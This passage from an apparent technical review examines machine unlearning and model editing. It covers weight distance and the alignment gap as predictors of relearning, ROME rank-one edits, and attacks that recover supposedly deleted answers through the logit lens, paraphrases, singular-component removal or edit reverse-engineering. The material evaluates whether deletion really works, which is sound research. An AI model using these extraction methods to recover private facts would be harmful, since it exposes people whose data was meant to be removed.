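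A barrier separated the original model from the retrained reference and from the models produced by Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse, but not from the SCRUB model. This might mean that a barrier, rather than distance, keeps a model from returning to its old state.

### Pushing the weights away on purpose

A correlation among existing methods can't show that distance makes knowledge less likely to return, because the methods differ in many other ways. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods to increase the distance.

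Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise alone produces an L2 distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. Weight Dist Reg has no noise. It fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights, so that it minimizes

L(retain) − c × (L2 distance from the original model),

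where c sets how strongly it pushes the models apart.

These two methods produced the largest distances of the 12 and resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. This is better evidence than the original correlation, because if distance had only happened to accompany some other feature of Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse, we would have little reason to expect both random noise and an explicit reward for distance to work.

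Neither method uses the forget set. Weight Distortion damages everything the network has learned, then repairs whatever the retained images require. It works as unlearning because the repair restores recognition of ordinary airplanes more readily than of atypical ones. Resistance to relearning could therefore come from either the distance from the original model or the damage.

A third new method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), lowers the loss on the retain set as usual, but also raises the loss of the network halfway between the original and unlearned models. This created a larger barrier between the two models than other methods did, while moving the weights relatively little. Its models resisted relearning less well than those from Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg, so the researchers concluded that L2 distance predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than barriers do.

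There were exceptions when the researchers changed the dataset or the network. CBFT resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Weight Dist Reg no longer resisted relearning on ResNet-34, a network with nearly twice as many weights. The researchers suspected that this was because they had reused the settings from the smaller network. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how far the larger network had moved, so this failure could be an exception to claim 4 or an example of it.

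The interpolation test has been less informative for language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested 46 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-weight Llama model. They found no barrier between the original model and any of the 42 versions made with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or their own pruning method, although these versions differed greatly in how much knowledge returned. They found a barrier only for the four versions made with another pruning method.

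Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked for low-loss paths, including curved ones, between pairs of unlearned models. One pair had been trained with RMU to forget MUSE's news articles, using different random seeds. Along the path between these two models, the scores for reproducing the articles and answering questions about them hardly changed, but the measure of privacy leakage, where zero matches the retrained reference, swung between −100 and +100. Models connected by a smooth path can therefore differ greatly in what an attacker could learn from them.

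### Distance, training time or damage?

In the main comparisons, Siddiqui and colleagues ran every unlearning method for 100 epochs. Catastrophic Forgetting, L1 Sparse, Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg trained only on the retain set during that time, whereas SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabeling also trained on the forget set. So the models that moved farthest had also trained for a long time without the forgotten images, and their knowledge might have faded for that reason, regardless of distance.

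The researchers also varied how long they ran unlearning for two of the methods. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Relearning again lasted ten epochs and used only the retain set.

| Method | Unlearning epochs | Forget set: unlearned, then relearned | Test images: unlearned, then relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 100.0, then 100.0 | 93.8, then 93.7 |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 10 | 94.5, then 99.3 | 92.5, then 93.4 |
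| Catastrophic Forgetting | 50 | 60.0, then 82.2 | 90.3, then 93.1 |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8, then 66.1 | 88.2, then 92.8 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5, then 61.1 | 84.5, then 90.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.8, then 61.4 | 86.3, then 89.9 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8, then 58.6 | 86.0, then 89.6 |

Catastrophic Forgetting needed nearly all of its 100 epochs to become resistant. Weight Distortion was about as resistant after one epoch as after 100, so long training on retained images can't explain its resistance. Long training also isn't enough by itself, since fine-tuning without a penalty didn't produce forgetting. Long training is therefore a less serious confound than the main comparison suggests, although it may still explain much of Catastrophic Forgetting's resistance.

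Damage to the model's general ability is harder to rule out. After one epoch, the Weight Distortion model scored about nine percentage points lower on test images than the barely changed Catastrophic Forgetting model. Relearning narrowed the gap, but it stayed above three points. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that, across their methods, the most resistant models had the lowest test accuracy. A network that is worse at recognizing objects in general may recover its knowledge of atypical airplanes less easily for that reason alone.

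The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that robust unlearning requires enough damage to destroy the structures behind a capability, but that this much damage doesn't guarantee the capability is gone. On this view, noise and Weight Dist Reg work because they damage the model, and distance roughly measures how much damage they have done. Separating the effect of distance from that of damage would require models at different distances from the original but with equal test accuracy.

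Moving the weights farther made the knowledge harder to recover, but relearning still raised accuracy above that of the reference model, which was retrained without the forgotten images. Weight Distortion ended at 58.6 per cent or higher on the forgotten airplanes, while the reference stayed just under 50. On Imagenette, a set of larger images, the reference reached 63.5 per cent after relearning, Weight Dist Reg 73.9, Weight Distortion 78.9 and SCRUB 93.4.

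### The alignment gap

Chen and colleagues object that L2 distance counts changes to all weights equally. Large changes to weights that the model needs for other tasks can ruin it, yet it would still score highly on a predictor based on distance. They propose the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, which measures whether the largest changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

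The calculation for a language model goes as follows:

1. Run 128 passages from the forget set and 128 from the retain set through the original model. For each input to each layer, record the average strength of its activation on the two sets, x(forget) and x(retain).
2. Give each weight a forget importance, F = |weight| × x(forget) / x(retain), and a retain importance, R = |weight| × x(retain) / x(forget). A tiny constant in the denominators prevents division by zero.
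3. Subtract the original weight from the unlearned one and square the result. Call this D.
4. Treat F, R and D as long lists with one entry per weight, and calculate the cosine similarity of F with D and of R with D. The cosine similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Here it runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when the large entries fall in the same places.
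5. Subtract: alignment gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

Take a layer with one output and four inputs. The following values are invented:

| Weight | Value | x(forget) | x(retain) | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Weight 1 matters most for the forget set, and weight 4 for the retain set. Suppose one unlearning method sets weight 1 to zero, so D is (4, 0, 0, 0). Both F and R have length √(16 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 4.36, and D has length 4. So cos(F, D) = 16 / (4.36 × 4) = 0.92 and cos(R, D) = 4 / (4.36 × 4) = 0.23, which makes the gap 0.69. Here is how that compares with two other updates:

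| Update | L2 distance | cos(F, D) | cos(R, D) | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set weight 1 to zero | 2 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Change every weight by 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Set weight 4 to zero | 2 | 0.23 | 0.92 | −0.69 |

All three updates have the same L2 distance, but the gap distinguishes them. The gap doesn't depend on distance. If an update becomes ten times larger but keeps its shape, every entry of D grows a hundredfold and both cosines stay the same. A large gap therefore can't be due to the update's size, but the gap also can't be used to tell when an update is too small to matter.

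### Why training on retained data might leave a change alone

Chen and colleagues have a specific reason to expect well-placed changes to last. The output of the four-weight layer is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄.

When the model trains on a passage, the gradient for weight wⱼ is the gradient for the output, dL/dy, multiplied by the input xⱼ. If the input is zero, the gradient is also zero, and gradient descent does not change the weight.

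Suppose input 1 is always zero on retained text, and a retained passage produces inputs (0, 3, 3, 4) with an output gradient of 0.5. The gradients for the four weights are then 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. If unlearning has set weight 1 to zero, training on this passage can't restore it. A forgotten passage with inputs (4, 3, 3, 2) and the same output gradient would give weight 1 a gradient of 2, so the weight is no longer protected once an attacker trains on the forget set.

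Real networks are rarely so clear-cut. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every weight matters to some extent for both sets, and that the argument covers only small steps. As training changes the earlier layers, an input that started at zero may become nonzero. Training may also change other weights so that they supply the missing information while the pruned weight stays at zero.

Another difficulty is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most of the relearning runs used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have recently been. A weight with consistently tiny gradients can therefore move nearly as far as one with large gradients. To protect its weight, an input has to be almost exactly inactive on retained text, and being much weaker there may not be enough. With plain gradient descent,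 where the size of each step is proportional to the gradient, no knowledge returned in any of the models tested. But even the reference barely changed, so the steps may have been too small to test the argument.

The form of the retained text matters too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that harmless text can revive forgotten content, even on a different topic, when the two share sentence structures, because they produce similar activations and gradients. TOFU uses the same kind of question-and-answer pairs for retained and forgotten authors, so training a model on questions about the retained authors could activate many of the inputs it once used to answer questions about Montenegro.

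### Which measure predicts recovery better?

Chen and colleagues compared the alignment gap with L2 distance on TOFU, using Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. They measured recovery with extraction strength (ES), which is higher when the model needs less of an answer to complete the rest word for word. If the model needs the first k of an answer's n tokens (words or parts of words), its ES is 1 − k/n, so a model that needs 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. Retrained references score about 0.06 in this comparison.

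The researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model for one epoch on the forget set and retain set together, and recorded how much its ES rose. They then ranked the models by this rise and by each predictor, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. The correlation would be −1 if models with higher predicted resistance always recovered less, and 0 if the rankings were unrelated, so a more negative value means a better predictor.

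The test covered 30 models, spanning five unlearning methods, three forget-set sizes and two model sizes. It left out controls that added random noise and models whose general abilities had collapsed. One of the five methods was the researchers' own, so they repeated the calculation without it.

| Models | L2 distance | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both sizes, all methods | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Both sizes, without their own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |
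| 1 billion weights, all methods | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| 1 billion weights, without their own method | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion weights, all methods | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| 3 billion weights, without their own method | +0.13 | −0.71 |

When the researchers' own method is excluded, distance has almost no relation to recovery. For the larger model, versions farther from the original even recover slightly more knowledge. Taken at face value, this is a serious problem for claim 4 in language models.

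The comparison is biased against L2 distance, though, because it mixes forget sets of different sizes. When the forget set grew from 2 authors to 20, GradDiff moved the smaller model farther (0.77 instead of 0.31), and ES rose more after relearning (by 0.43 instead of 0.17). NPO shows the same pattern. A larger forget set can increase both distance and recovery, which hides any protection that distance provides. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, similarly note that removing shallowly learned data may take little change to the weights, whereas removing a concept spread through the network may take much more.

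One can correct for this by comparing the four other methods only within the same model size and forget set, as Siddiqui and colleagues did with image classifiers. With the values Chen and colleagues list for each model, the six correlations for L2 distance range from −1 to 0 and average −0.43. This is much stronger than the pooled correlation of −0.10, although each of the six is based on only four models.

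Nearly all of this improvement comes from Selective Pruning, an older technique that removes parts of the network. It moved the weights by 120 to 192, while GradDiff, NPO and RMU, which adjust weights throughout the network, moved them by only 0.3 to 3.1. The retrained references lie 2.8 to 5.3 from the originals. Without Selective Pruning, the six correlations average −0.08. Distance therefore helped to distinguish pruning from the other three methods, but it barely predicted which of their updates would last.

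The alignment gap has a similar limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplied by 100, it ranges from −0.002 to 0.016 for the dense methods, from 0.2 to 1.6 for Selective Pruning, and from about 2 to 6 for their own method. A dense update resembles the example in which every weight changes equally, so its two cosines nearly cancel, and the remaining differences are too small to rank dense methods reliably. But developers use dense methods most often, and the amount of knowledge that returned after them varied widely. For the larger model with 20 authors to forget, ES rose by 0.34 after NPO and by 0.78 after RMU.

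Recalculating the reported correlations from the individual results reproduces those for L2 distance exactly, but not those for the alignment gap. Excluding the researchers' own method, the listed alignment gap scores give about −0.3 for each model size, not the reported −0.85 and −0.71. Rounding has left some scores tied, but however the ties are broken, the correlations are no stronger than −0.42 and −0.36. The published coefficients may come from another version of the score. Using the listed scores, the alignment gap still predicts whether knowledge returns better than L2 distance does on the larger model, but the two predict it about equally well on the smaller one.

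The result also depends on the importance measure. The researchers tried five measures on the same 15 small models. The activation-based measure gave the reported −0.92, while one based on squared gradients gave +0.57, which would predict resistance in the wrong direction. Choosing the best of five measures on the same models that supply the headline result may make that result look stronger than it would on new models. Ataee and Triantafillou use squared gradients for a different purpose, to measure how unlearning changes the model's sensitivity to a text. They caution that a large change is evidence of altered structure but doesn't prove removal.

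L2 distance needs only the original and unlearned weights, but the alignment gap also needs samples of both the forget set and the retain set. A developer will usually have these samples, but an outside auditor may not, and someone who has deleted the forget set to satisfy a privacy request can't calculate the gap afterwards. When the data is available, calculating the gap takes 25 seconds on the smaller model, compared with about half an hour for the shortest relearning test.

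So neither L2 distance nor the alignment gap can replace a relearning test. L2 distance predicts recovery somewhat in the image classifiers, but very little among dense language-model methods. The evidence for the alignment gap is mainly that well-placed pruning resists recovery better than dense updates do, which doesn't show that the score is related to forgetting in general.

### A pruning method built on the gap

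Chen and colleagues also used their idea to design an unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning. Within each row of a weight matrix, it ranks the weights by F, by R and by absolute size, and gives each weight the score

rank(F) − β × rank(R) + λ × rank(|weight|).

It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually 3 per cent of those in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A larger β protects weights that matter for the retain set, and λ steers the selection towards weights large enough that removing them has an effect.

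Using ranks was essential. When the researchers instead pruned the 3 per cent of weights with the highest F, the model's utility, a combined score for its performance on everything it should retain, fell to zero. F includes the size of the weight, so the weights it marks as critical for the forget set tend to be large ones that the whole model relies on.

With ranks and 20 authors to forget, the method brought the smaller model's ES to 0.062, almost equal to the retrained reference's 0.060, but utility was only 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the reference. Pruning more weights made the forgetting harder to reverse but reduced utility further. When the share of pruned weights rose from 0.5 to 10 per cent, training on the retain set raised ES by 0.026 instead of 0.055, and utility fell from 0.54 to 0.14. The L2 distance grew from 61 to 178, and the alignment gap also rose. Within this one method,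 distance, the alignment gap, resistance to reversal and damage all increased together, much as distance and damage did in the image classifiers.

Damage doesn't explain all of the resistance, since the pruned models recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less than RMU models of similar utility. But the knowledge still came back with enough training. The researchers continued fine-tuning on the combined forget and retain sets for up to ten epochs, with these ES scores:

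| Epochs of relearning | Retrained reference | Forget-Retain Pruning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.318 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

This training uses the forget set, so the retrained reference's score also rose, to 0.365. The pruned model reached 0.752, more than twice as high, though the two had started almost equal. Its advantage over NPO had also become small. Forget-Retain Pruning slowed the return of the knowledge but, judged against the retrained reference, had not removed it.

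## Do rank-one edits show that a tiny change can remove a fact?

Forget-Retain Pruning usually changes about 3 per cent of the weights in the feed-forward layers. Model editing methods can change a single fact by adding one rank-one matrix to one layer. If such an edit removed the old fact, claim 1 would be false when the size of a change is measured by its rank.

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, but other researchers have since tried to delete facts with it.

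### How ROME rewrites a fact

GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Suppose we want it to answer "Paris".

Meng and colleagues first looked for where the model retrieves such facts. They ran the model on 1,000 prompts, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. In a third run they kept the noise but restored some of the original activations. Restoring those at the subject's last token, around the fifteenth layer, raised the probability to 15.0 per cent. Further tests suggested that the retrieval happens in the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

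Each feed-forward layer contains two matrices. ROME leaves the first alone and treats the second, W, as a store of keys and values. A key k is the vector of activations that enters W when the model reads a subject's name. The value is the vector Wk that comes out, which carries information about the subject to later layers. To change a fact, ROME changes the value that W returns for one key:

1. Find the key. Put the subject's name after 50 short random texts, record the vector that enters W at the name's last token, and take the average.
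2. Find a new value v. Search for the vector that would make "Paris" most probable if the layer returned it, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". No weights change in this step.
3. Change W so that it returns v for the key k.

Many matrices would satisfy step 3. ROME picks the one that disturbs the values for other keys least, measured by squared error. This has an exact solution:

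W(new) = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The column vector v − Wk is the difference between the value we want for the key k and the value W currently returns. The covariance term C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text. C shows which inputs tend to be active together. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so its rank is one.

Suppose a matrix W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the key k is (1, 0), the new value v is (0, 2), and C is the identity matrix. W returns (2, 0) for this key, so v − Wk = (−2, 2). The update then has rows (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). The new matrix returns (0, 2) for the key (1, 0), as intended, and still returns (0, 1) for the key (0, 1).

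Now suppose that the two inputs tend to be active together, so that C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The update then has rows (−2, 1) and (2, −1), and it still gives the right value for k. For the common input (1, 1), the first update changes the output by (−2, 2) and the second by only (−1, 1). For the rarer input (1, −1), the first changes it by (−2, 2) and the second by (−3, 3). The covariance term thus reduces an edit's side effects on common inputs and increases them on rare ones.

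### How much one edit changes

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements that initially tend to be less probable than the truth under the model. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer and with a version that limits how much any single weight can change. The figures are percentages over 7,500 test cases on GPT-2 XL. The last column shows how often the true answer was still more probable than the false one for similar subjects that the edit should not have changed.

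| Model | New answer more probable: same prompt | New answer more probable: rephrased prompts | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with capped changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After a ROME edit, the new answer was on average 98 percentage points more probable than the old one on the original prompt, and 63 points more probable on rephrased prompts. A low-rank change to a single matrix can therefore have a large effect on behaviour. The effect also extended beyond the original wording, since the new answer was usually still more probable than the old one when the question was rephrased.

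Capped fine-tuning did worse, working on almost every original prompt but on fewer than half of the rephrased ones. This fits the intuition behind claim 1, because the method that kept every weight close to its old value also produced the shallowest change in behaviour. But the two methods differ in more than the cap, and ROME's results show that a change can be small in rank and still generalize well.

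### Low rank is not small size

In the first worked example, the update has an L2 norm, or length, of √(4 + 4) = 2.83, while W has a norm of √(4 + 1) = 2.24. The update is larger than the matrix it changes, even though it has the lowest rank any change can have. With correlated inputs, the update's norm is larger still, at 3.16.

When C is the identity, the norm of a ROME update is the length of v − Wk divided by the length of k. Any other C gives a norm at least that large. The size of the update therefore depends on how far the new value, v, is from the old one, Wk, and an update of rank one doesn't limit that distance.

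Comparing a matrix's norm before and after an edit can hide the change completely. The edited matrix in the first example has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1), so its norm is still 2.24, although the edit moved it by 2.83. In general, again with C as the identity,

‖W(new)‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖².

The norm rises only if the new value is longer than the old one. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses these lengths to analyse repeated edits. Under scaling assumptions drawn from observed edits, it predicts that the matrix's expected squared norm grows exponentially, and measurements on a logarithmic scale support the prediction. The growth is exponential if each new value tends to be longer than the old one by a similar factor, because the old values in later edits also get longer as the matrix grows.

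*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) measured the growth directly in GPT-2 XL. The norm of the edited matrices always increased under four editing methods, including ROME, while the norms of the other layers stayed constant. The average norm of the activations fell at the same time, so the larger weights did not produce larger outputs.

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) measures how much the edited matrices of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 grow after 5,000 and 10,000 edits with two later methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads each update over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the squared error. AlphaEdit restricts its updates to directions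 that should leave existing facts undisturbed. The norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and to twice their original size with AlphaEdit.

These results give a lower limit for the size of an average edit. If a matrix's norm has grown tenfold, the matrix must have moved by at least nine times its original norm. Over 10,000 edits, that averages at least 0.09 per cent of the original norm per edit. For AlphaEdit the limit is 0.01 per cent. The updates may be much larger, because edits can partly cancel one another or, as in the worked example, move a matrix without increasing its norm. Later edits may also be larger than the first, so we can't infer the size of a single edit to a fresh model from these averages.

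The accumulated change can also harm a model's general abilities. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) attributes this harm under repeated ROME edits to noise that pulls the matrix away from its original state. Shrinking each update after calculating it may not prevent this. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) shows only that such shrinking keeps the norm under the same theoretical ceiling as before, and the ceiling grows at the same rate.

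An edit looks smaller relative to the whole model than relative to the matrix it changes. In GPT-2 XL, ROME changes a matrix with 1,600 by 6,400 entries, or about 10 million of the model's 1.5 billion weights. If weights are about the same size throughout the model, the matrix's norm is √(10.24 / 1,500), or about 8 per cent, of the model's norm. Even an edit with the same norm as the matrix would then change the model's weights by only about 8 per cent of their norm.

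An edit can also be small by L2 distance and still dominate a matrix in one direction. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces called singular components, whose sizes are called singular values. The squared singular values add up to the squared norm of the matrix. For example, a matrix with 1,600 components of size 1 has a norm of 40. A rank-one edit of size 2 is 5 per cent of that norm, but twice as large as any component of the original matrix. ROME edits often stand out in this way, which makes it possible to undo them.

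### What the other layers still hold

ROME changes one layer, but Meng and colleagues' own experiments suggest that a model may draw on several to produce an answer. When they restored the output of a single feed-forward layer in the noisy runs, the effect was generally negligible. They had to restore ten neighbouring layers together to bring the average probability of the right answer back to 15.0 per cent, and they inferred that the decisive information builds up across layers.

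ROME chooses the new value by searching for a vector that makes the whole network output "Paris" while all the other layers work as before. The vector only has to outweigh whatever those layers contribute towards "Seattle", and the procedure doesn't require that contribution to disappear.

An edit also covers only one direction of a fact. Meng and colleagues point out that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Similarly, an edit to the key for Carmen Montenegro might stop a model from naming her genre but still let it name her when asked for an author of historical fiction.

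### Extracting deleted answers

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) ran an early test of whether the old answers survive. They took 587 CounterFact facts for which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already gave the correct one-token answer. For each fact, they used ROME to make the model answer "dummy" instead, then tried to recover the old answer.

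They counted an attack as successful if the answer appeared among 20 candidates. They reasoned that an attacker might be able to check 20 guesses, as with a password, and that someone who has asked a company to delete a phone number would not be satisfied if it still appeared in a list of 20.

Two of their attacks used the model's internals. A model normally converts its final activations into a score for every possible next token. Applying the same conversion to an earlier layer, a technique known as the logit lens, gives a provisional ranking of answers. One attack collected the top four tokens from each of five layers. The other collected the tokens whose probability changed most from one layer to the next, and recovered 38 per cent of the deleted answers, or 18 per cent with only one guess. A third attack, which used no internals, gave the model four automatic paraphrases of the question,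 sampled five answers to each, and recovered 29 per cent.

Patil and colleagues then looked for a better deletion objective. The most effective, the Max-Entropy defence, makes the provisional rankings at many layers as close to uniform as possible. It cut the second attack's success rate from 38 to 2.4 per cent, but paraphrasing still recovered 28 per cent.

Their comparison of objectives is especially useful for claim 1, because every edit was a rank-one change to the same layer of the same model. The figures are percentages of answers recovered. For each objective, "internals" gives the result of the more successful of the two attacks that used the model's internals. The second dataset, zsRE, contains short questions and answers derived from Wikipedia.

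| What the edit trains the model to do | CounterFact: internals | CounterFact: paraphrases | zsRE: internals | zsRE: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 37.7 | 29.0 | 59.1 | 13.0 |
| Make the old answer improbable | 25.4 | 22.8 | 43.8 | 15.6 |
| Give a particular false answer | 99.8 | 20.1 | 45.1 | 10.4 |
| Flatten the rankings inside the network | 2.4 | 27.9 | 2.9 | 18.5 |

On CounterFact, when the edit installed a false answer, as ROME edits normally do, the old answer was still in the model in almost every case. When the edit aimed only to make the old answer improbable, about a quarter of the answers could still be recovered. The rank and layer were the same for both edits, so this large difference came from the objective. On zsRE, however, the two objectives gave almost equal results, so we can't conclude that erasing an answer generally works better than replacing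 it.

Changing more of the network did not help either. MEMIT, which spread the update over three layers, left 89 per cent of the zsRE answers recoverable when it was used to train the model to respond with "dummy". Patil and colleagues suggest that distributing an edit may make it more vulnerable, but note that the MEMIT edits may have been weaker.

Stronger edits made paraphrased prompts less successful at recovering the fact, but they also did more damage to the rest of the model. With an aggressive version of the defence against paraphrases, the change in accuracy on neighbouring facts reached 27.8 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for the ordinary version. The pruned language models and the noisy image classifiers showed the same trade-off.

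The 99.8 per cent recovery rate is stronger evidence of suppression than the 38 per cent figure, because it is much harder to explain by guesswork. There was no retrained reference, and 20 guesses are a lot for some questions. A model that had never read about a person might well include their native language among 20 candidates. The 38 per cent figure therefore doesn't show by itself that the answers were easier to recover than they would be from a model that never learned them.

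For the same reason, the 2.4 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks. A model that lacked the fact would still favour plausible answers, and some of them would be right by chance. A rate this low may mean that the edit has scrambled the signals the attack reads. Results from GPT-2 XL support this interpretation. The Max-Entropy defence reduced the first internal attack's success rate on that model to 6.3 per cent, but the second attack still succeeded 41.4 per cent of the time.

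### Undoing an edit without the original weights

Anyone who has the original weights can undo a ROME edit by putting them back. This doesn't show what the edited model still holds, because the information comes from outside it. If someone can restore the old answer from the edited weights alone, that is better evidence that the model still holds it.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, found a simple way to reverse an edit. They split the edited matrix into its singular components, dropped the largest few, and put the remainder back into the model. They reasoned that an edit has to be very prominent to force a new answer, so it should lie among the largest components. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component and the edit were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit seemed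 to be spread over several components.

They tested 310 ROME edits on each of four models. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model's next token matched the original model's.

| Components dropped | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 87.1 | 32.3 | 5.5 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 91.3 | 77.4 | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| 15 | 93.9 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 62.6 |
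| Best number | 94.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 62.9 |

Dropping a component doesn't restore the old value. In the worked example, the edited matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1) has only one component, so dropping it leaves only zeros, and the old value can't be worked out from the edited matrix alone. In a real model, dropping the component that carries the edit also removes whatever the original matrix held in the same direction. If the old answer comes back, it must come from the rest of the matrix or from other layers. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that no single feed-forward layer accounts for most of a model's recall of a fact.

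But the percentages probably overstate how many facts came back. Youssef and colleagues compared only the next token, and the original model often didn't continue with a fact. Given the prompt "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at", the original Qwen2.5 continued with "the age of 8", and so did the model after reversal. A model that had never read about Fairbairn might do the same. Another edit made GPT-2 XL place the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Glasgow, and after reversal the model placed them in Athens again, which is better evidence that a fact survived.

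Youssef and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities for all possible next tokens with those of the original models, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For GPT-2 XL, the divergence fell from 6.04 after the edit to 0.01 after they dropped 11 components, so the whole distribution, including the probabilities of less likely answers, was almost exactly restored. For Qwen2.5, it fell only from 8.99 to 1.53, leaving a substantial difference.

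The cases where the old answer did not return are not evidence that it was gone. With 15 components dropped, Qwen2.5 still gave the edited answer about a quarter of the time, so in those cases the method had not removed the edit. GPT-J almost never gave the edited answer at that point, but about a fifth of its next tokens still differed from the original ones. Some of these differences may mean that the fact was lost. Others may be harmless rewordings, as when GPT-2 XL gave "footballer" instead of "soccer player", or damage from dropping the components.

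Other editing methods were harder to reverse. The best reversal rates for MEMIT were 75 per cent on Mistral 7B and 55 per cent on Qwen2.5. For AlphaEdit, Youssef and colleagues had to drop 475 components from each edited matrix to restore 81 per cent of the original outputs on GPT-2 XL, and 2,162 components to restore 64 per cent on Llama 3. They think this is because AlphaEdit's changes stand out less from the rest of the matrix. If so, AlphaEdit is harder to reverse because its edits are harder to find, which doesn't suggest that it removes more of the old knowledge.

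An edit can also reveal its subject. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) points out that every row of a ROME update is a multiple of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where k is the key for the edited subject. Someone who subtracts the original weights from the edited ones can therefore compare this direction with the keys of candidate names and work out whose entry changed. If a company published both versions of a model, someone could use this method to identify Montenegro from the edit meant to delete her entry.

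### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Dropping the largest components undoes every edit in the matrix. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to undo only the edits they chose. Their method needs the edited model and the subjects and relations of the facts to restore, but not the original weights or the old answers.

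They keep the large components and scale each entry of the vectors that make them up by an adjustable factor between 0 and 1. Training then shrinks the entries that matter for the chosen facts. It aims to match the predictions of the edited model with its largest components removed, which roughly approximates the original model. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the last token of the subject's name, where ROME makes its edit.

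In one experiment they made 100 CounterFact edits and then tried to reverse 50 of them. The figures below are percentages. The test prompts are worded differently from the editing prompts, so the edited model matched the original on some of the chosen facts even before any reversal.

| Model and editing method | Chosen facts match original: before reversal | Chosen facts match original: after | Other edits kept: selective method | Other edits kept: dropping components |
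|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 21 | 96 | 74 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 31 | 84 | 90 | 31 |
| Llama 3 (8B), ROME | 28 | 76 | 84 | 31 |
| Llama 3 (8B), MEMIT | 21 | 59 | 55 | 24 |
| Llama 3 (8B), AlphaEdit | 26 | 50 | 57 | 35 |

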